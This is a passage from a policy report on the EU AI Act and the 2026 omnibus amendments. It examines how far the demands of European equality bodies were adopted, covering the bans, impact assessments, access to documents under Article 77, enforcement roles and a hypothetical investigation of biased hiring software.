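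The two networks also wanted broad bans on several biometric and policing uses. They argued that the exceptions under negotiation were disproportionate and that there was no compelling evidence that these uses helped public security. The adopted bans are narrower:

- Biometric categorisation: the Act bans systems that infer certain sensitive traits, such as race, religious belief or sexual orientation, from individuals' biometric data. Sex, age and disability are not on the list.
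- Emotion recognition: the ban covers only workplaces and education, with an exception for medical or safety reasons, according to the European Union's *Article 5* (2024). Police and shops may still use it, subject to other rules.
- Live facial recognition: police may not use it in public places, except for specified purposes such as finding certain victims or suspects of serious crimes. They must normally obtain authorisation and complete a FRIA first. The ban does not cover private companies that use the technology for their own purposes.
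- Predictive policing: the Act bans predictions that a person will commit a crime only if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits, as *EU AI Act prohibited practices* summarises.

Equinet and ENNHRI got the separate ban on predictive policing they had requested, instead of an addition to the ban on social scoring. They had also wanted the ban to cover administrative offences, and to cover predictions that a human verifies, because officials may trust a biased system too readily. The final ban covers neither administrative offences nor systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime.

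The omnibus banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026, with limits on when a provider is responsible. The recitals identify women as the main victims of non-consensual intimate images, so the ban on systems that generate them also has an equality purpose, although it was not among the demands in the joint statement.

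### Article 27 and the new start dates

Nobody has to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 until 2 December 2027. The omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III uses, including Article 27, to that date from 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

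A public authority using a high-risk system that was already on the market before the new start date has until 2 August 2030 to comply. For private deployers, the Act covers such a system only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit-scoring system without ever carrying out a FRIA, although the GDPR and discrimination law would still apply.

The omnibus left unchanged who must carry out a FRIA and what it must contain, but changed how the FRIA relates to the DPIA. Article 27 originally provided that a FRIA would "complement" a DPIA that already met some of the FRIA requirements. Deployers may now refer to the relevant parts of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. This saves work where the two assessments overlap, but a DPIA that deals mainly with data security will not show which groups a system may disadvantage.

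Much therefore depends on the template questionnaire that the Commission's AI Office must produce for deployers. ENNHRI (2025) asked the Commission to consult human rights institutions and other stakeholders on it. A year later, according to the preprint *Proposing PaFRIA*, there was still no template. If the questionnaire asks whom the deployer consulted and how it tested for unequal results, it could encourage some of what Equinet wanted, but it cannot make consultation a legal duty.

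In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) criticises the omnibus for the opposite reason. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the omnibus only postponed that problem.

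## The role of equality bodies in enforcing the Act

Market surveillance authorities, the national authorities that enforce the AI Act, can investigate AI systems and order companies to correct or withdraw them. In its July 2023 recommendations for the trilogues, Equinet asked that equality bodies take part in most of this work. The Act adopted almost exactly the wording Equinet had proposed on access to documents. But in July 2026, six days before equality bodies could have started using their direct access to those documents, the omnibus removed it.

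### Five roles for an equality body

Equinet sought or supported five roles for equality bodies:

- Being informed: an authority that found a risk of discrimination would have to tell equality bodies immediately.
- Being consulted: authorities would cooperate with equality bodies on discrimination complaints, and equality bodies would help to train their staff. Equinet argued that this would combine technical expertise with knowledge of discrimination law.
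- Seeing documents: some member states had given equality bodies no power to demand information, so Equinet wanted the same power everywhere. It added that the volume and complexity of the files could defeat an equality body even if it had access.
- Lodging complaints: victims often do not know that a system has disadvantaged them, so equality bodies should be able to complain in their own name, without an identified victim.
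- Ordering correction or withdrawal: Parliament's draft gave this power to equality bodies as well as to the main enforcement authority, and Equinet supported it.

Equinet's main argument was that two separate enforcement systems could reach contradictory findings. For example, an equality body might decide that a bank's credit model discriminates against women, while the market surveillance authority clears it. Equinet wrote that over 30 equality bodies across all EU member states already decided cases and issued sanctions. This overstates the powers of some of them, such as the Dutch Institute, which cannot impose fines.

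The market surveillance authority and the equality body can reach different conclusions about a system without contradicting each other, because the authority decides whether the system meets the Act's requirements and the equality body decides whether someone has broken discrimination law. A company can use a technically sound system in a discriminatory way. Article 82 allows for this by letting the authority, after consulting the equality body, demand measures against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights. The risk of contradictory findings is greater when both institutions judge the same thing, such as whether training data is biased against women.

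The main counter-argument is that overlapping powers create confusion. The internet industry association eco warned against "parallel or competing competences" between the EU and national levels. The same objection applies to Parliament's draft, under which an equality body could have ordered a company to withdraw software that the main authority had approved. Equinet's concern about contradictory findings is therefore a good reason for consultation, but also a reason not to let both institutions issue orders.

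Neither equality bodies nor market surveillance authorities have all the necessary expertise. The legal scholars Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler (2025), in *Article 77. Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights*, doubt that national rights bodies are ready to use their new powers, and note that some equality bodies lack crucial tools. The European Disability Forum points out in its *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) that market surveillance authorities mainly know about technology and products, not discrimination. These gaps favour joint investigations with one institution responsible for the final order, which is close to what the Act provides.

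### What the negotiators adopted

The table compares the two institutions' positions with what Equinet requested and with the Act as published in the Official Journal in 2024. "Authority" means the market surveillance authority, which Parliament's draft called the national supervisory authority.

| Draft provision (final) | Council, 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Equinet, July 2023 | Official Journal, 2024 | Result |
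|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recital 79 (recital 157) | Protects equality bodies' powers and independence; access to documents | Access to documents | Both, plus a reference to the planned directives on equality bodies and their resources | Both, without the reference | Partly adopted |
| Art. 59(4) (Art. 70) | Authority needs well-qualified staff | Staff must understand fundamental rights, among other subjects | Equality bodies help to train staff | Staff must understand fundamental rights; no role for equality bodies | Dropped |
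| Art. 63(7) (Art. 74) | Member states facilitate coordination between authorities | Authorities must coordinate | Authorities must cooperate, including on non-discrimination | Member states facilitate coordination | Dropped |
| Art. 64(3) (Art. 77(1)) | Access to documents, with non-discrimination named | Access to documents | Council's reference to non-discrimination, plus "in accessible language and format" | Contains both | Adopted |
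| Art. 64(4) (Art. 77(2)) | Public national list of bodies with access | Same, plus a Commission website | Parliament's wording | Public national list only | Partly adopted |
| Art. 64(5) (Art. 77(3)) | Testing if documents are insufficient | Same | Also if documents are not clear or accessible enough | Testing if documents are insufficient | Dropped |
| Art. 65(2) (Art. 79) | Authority informs equality bodies of risks to rights; it alone orders correction | Authority informs them immediately and cooperates fully; they can also order correction | Parliament's wording | Authority informs them and cooperates fully; it alone orders correction | Partly adopted |
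| Art. 68a (Art. 85) | Anyone may complain, under a different article | Affected people may complain and learn the outcome | Equality bodies may also complain; authority cooperates with them | Any person or organisation may complain; no duty to report the outcome or to involve equality bodies | Partly adopted |
| Art. 68b (none) | None | Right to challenge the authority in court | Parliament's wording | None | Dropped |
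| Art. 68c (Art. 86) | None | Right to an explanation of a decision, including the input data | Parliament's wording | Right to an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | Partly adopted |

Article 85 does not mention equality bodies, but it allows "any natural or legal person" to complain to a market surveillance authority. An equality body with legal personality can therefore complain in its own name and without a victim, a better result for Equinet than the omission suggests. However, the authority need not investigate, and because the final Act omits the proposed Article 68b, an equality body must rely on national law to challenge the authority's failure to act.

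Negotiators also dropped the word "immediately" from Parliament's proposed duty to inform equality bodies of risks. Ireland's equality body, IHREC, later asked for time limits when it commented on planned EU guidance about Article 77 in its *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025). A separate article requires authorities to report serious incidents to equality bodies, and IHREC wanted this notice on the same or the next working day.

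### "In accessible language and format"

Article 77(1) of the 2024 Act, which the European Commission's *Article 77* reproduces, contains the phrase "in accessible language and format". In Equinet's comparison of the drafts, the phrase appears only in Equinet's own column.

In the same sentence, both institutions' drafts gave access to documents necessary for "the fulfilment of the competences under their mandate". Equinet proposed "effectively fulfilling their mandate" instead, and the final article uses the same words here too, except that "mandate" is plural. Equinet also proposed deleting the condition that bodies act within the limits of their jurisdiction, but negotiators kept it.

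Two matches in one sentence are unlikely to be a coincidence. Neither institution's position contained these words, so negotiators probably added them during the trilogues, which had begun only weeks before Equinet published its proposal. Most likely, someone in the talks used Equinet's text.

This does not prove who introduced the words, or that Equinet persuaded anyone. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler list the phrase about accessible language among the minor additions to the article without naming its author. No trilogue document identifying the author has come to light, nor has another organisation's proposal with the same words. A government or an MEP could have taken the wording from Equinet or from a source that Equinet also used. EU law often requires accessible information, so the first phrase alone would be much weaker evidence. The working tables in which negotiators recorded each compromise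 might show when the words entered the text.

The phrase may have practical value. IHREC complained that the draft guidance omitted it, and wanted equality bodies to be able to choose between raw data and material that a lawyer without AI expertise could use. It also argued that inaccessible documents are "by definition" insufficient, which would entitle an equality body to request a technical test. If authorities accept this interpretation, Equinet will in effect get the amendment to Article 64(5) that negotiators rejected.

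### How the omnibus changed access to documents

The original Article 77 did not say whom equality bodies should ask for documents. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission interpreted it as allowing direct requests to providers and deployers, if national law gave the equality body suitable powers. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed routing requests through the market surveillance authority, and Parliament and Council agreed. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, before Article 77 was due to apply on 2 August.

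According to the adopted text on EUR-Lex, the authority must give the equality body access and, where necessary, obtain the documents from the company "without undue delay". The recitals describe this as a clarification to reinforce cooperation. A single route could also spare companies duplicate requests. IHREC, one of nine Irish bodies with Article 77 powers, had warned of duplication and suggested a single national gateway for notifications and cooperation, but it opposed letting the authority control access to documents.

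Equinet and ENNHRI objected in a joint statement on 12 March 2026. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights sent the statement to the Dutch Senate with its own submission, *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026). The two networks warned that authorities might delay requests or filter information, and that equality bodies would depend on the authorities' capacity and willingness to act. They also saw a possible conflict with Article 8 of Directive 2024/1499 on standards for equality bodies, which gives these bodies effective rights to the information they need to establish discrimination.

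The European Disability Forum shared these concerns. The *Open Letter Safeguard AI Act* (2026) from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, described the oversight powers of fundamental rights bodies as "seriously weakened" under the positions then being discussed.

The final omnibus meets some of these objections. It protects equality bodies' independence, and its recitals confirm that these bodies keep any power they have under other EU or national law to request information directly from companies. This greatly reduces the conflict with the directive. Equality bodies with strong national powers lose little, but those without them depend entirely on the market surveillance authority. Equinet had warned about such differences between countries in 2023.

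The omnibus also expanded the article. Access to documents is no longer limited to matters concerning high-risk systems from Annex III, a change that IHREC had welcomed. Authorities and equality bodies must also "cooperate closely", which resembles the amendment to Article 63(7) that Equinet failed to get in 2023. By 2026, however, the two networks worried that a mutual duty could burden equality bodies and affect their independence. They wanted it moved to a recital, but legislators kept it in the article.

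Equinet's phrase remained, modified to "accessible language and machine-readable format". Machine-readable files help statisticians look for bias, but lawyers still need the accessible language.

### A hiring tool that may disadvantage women

Suppose that in 2028, when the high-risk rules will apply, several women tell an equality body that a retailer's new CV-screening software rejected them, although men with similar experience got interviews. Article 86 lets the women ask the retailer to explain the software's role and the main elements of its decisions. The equality body may see a pattern in these explanations that no single applicant could see.

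The equality body can then ask the market surveillance authority for documents on how the provider built the software and checked it for bias. IHREC lists relevant facts, including where the data came from, whom they represent and how error rates differ between protected groups. If the authority doesn't have the documents, it must obtain them from the provider or the retailer. The retailer is a private employer, so it usually won't have a fundamental rights impact assessment.

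If the documents don't settle the matter, the equality body can make a reasoned request for a test. The authority must organise it within a reasonable time and closely involve the equality body. The test might, for example, compare the scores given to pairs of CVs that differ only in signs of the applicant's sex. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler point out that the Act does not specify what kind of test an equality body can request. According to IHREC, "close involvement" in the draft guidance included consultation on the test plan and access to detailed results.

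Only the national authority can use the Act to order the provider to correct or withdraw the software. The equality body can submit evidence and a complaint. If the provider built the software on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office supervises the provider instead, while the national authority remains responsible for the retailer.

None of this compensates the women or establishes that the retailer broke discrimination law. To do either, the equality body must use national law, by helping the women sue or, where allowed, by deciding the case or suing in its own name. Test results showing that women systematically receive lower scores could establish a presumption of indirect discrimination. But the equality body must follow the Act's confidentiality rules, which could make it harder to use the documents in public proceedings.

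National law matters even more if the software was on the market before the high-risk rules start in December 2027, because the provider may never have had to create the documents the equality body needs.

### Access to files on general-purpose models

A general-purpose model can be used in many products, so a bias in it may spread to all of them. In their joint statement of late 2023, Equinet and ENNHRI asked for access to the technical documentation that the AI Office collects on such models, similar to the access planned for high-risk systems. They also wanted the AI Office to notify them of risks to fundamental rights and to accept their complaints.

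The 2024 Act granted none of these requests. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler regretted that Article 77 covers only high-risk systems. Model providers must give their documentation on request to the AI Office and to the national authorities responsible for the Act, but equality bodies are not normally among those authorities. The right to complain to the AI Office about a model's provider belongs to companies that build on the model.

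The omnibus may have given equality bodies part of what they wanted. The amended Act makes the AI Office responsible for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in very large online platforms. For these systems, the Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority and can act on complaints under Article 85. Equality bodies can therefore argue that Article 77 lets them request documents on these systems from the Office. Whether they can also request files on the underlying model is less certain, because the Office supervises models under separate rules.

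### Lists, resources and standards

Member states had until 2 November 2024 to publish their lists of Article 77 bodies. Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence* summarises Austria's list, which covers fields including equal treatment, data protection, child protection and elections. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler warned that governments could interpret the article differently because it does not make clear which institutions qualify. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) also noted the delays in designating enforcement authorities. These delays matter more since the omnibus, because an equality body needs a market surveillance authority to send its requests to.

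IHREC argued that being on the list brings extra work, such as taking part in technical tests, and that governments must fund this work in line with the 2024 directives on standards for equality bodies. Equinet had asked for a change to recital 79 so that the Act would refer to the directives. The Act does not include the reference. Governments have the same duties under the directives without it, but they can more easily overlook equality bodies when planning budgets for the Act.

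To prepare its members for this work, Equinet released a handbook in February 2025, *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, by the Oxford researcher Mittelstadt (2024). Germany's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency paid for it. The handbook predates the omnibus, so equality bodies can no longer rely on any advice in it about requesting documents directly under Article 77. Equinet's Milla Vidina also commented on the Council of Europe's AI guidelines for equality bodies.

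Equinet also helps write the technical standards for the Act. It has liaison status in Joint Technical Committee 21, which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up for AI. Equinet describes itself as the only organisation there with dedicated legal expertise on equality and an independent seat. A technology lawyer represented it on the committee, according to Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Now that the AI Act has been politically agreed what's next*. In January 2026 the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) signed an agreement to contribute too.

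The official standards could affect equality bodies' later investigations. Providers that follow them are presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. If a standard requires providers to report error rates separately for women and men, an equality body can request those figures; otherwise, it may have to ask for a test to produce them.
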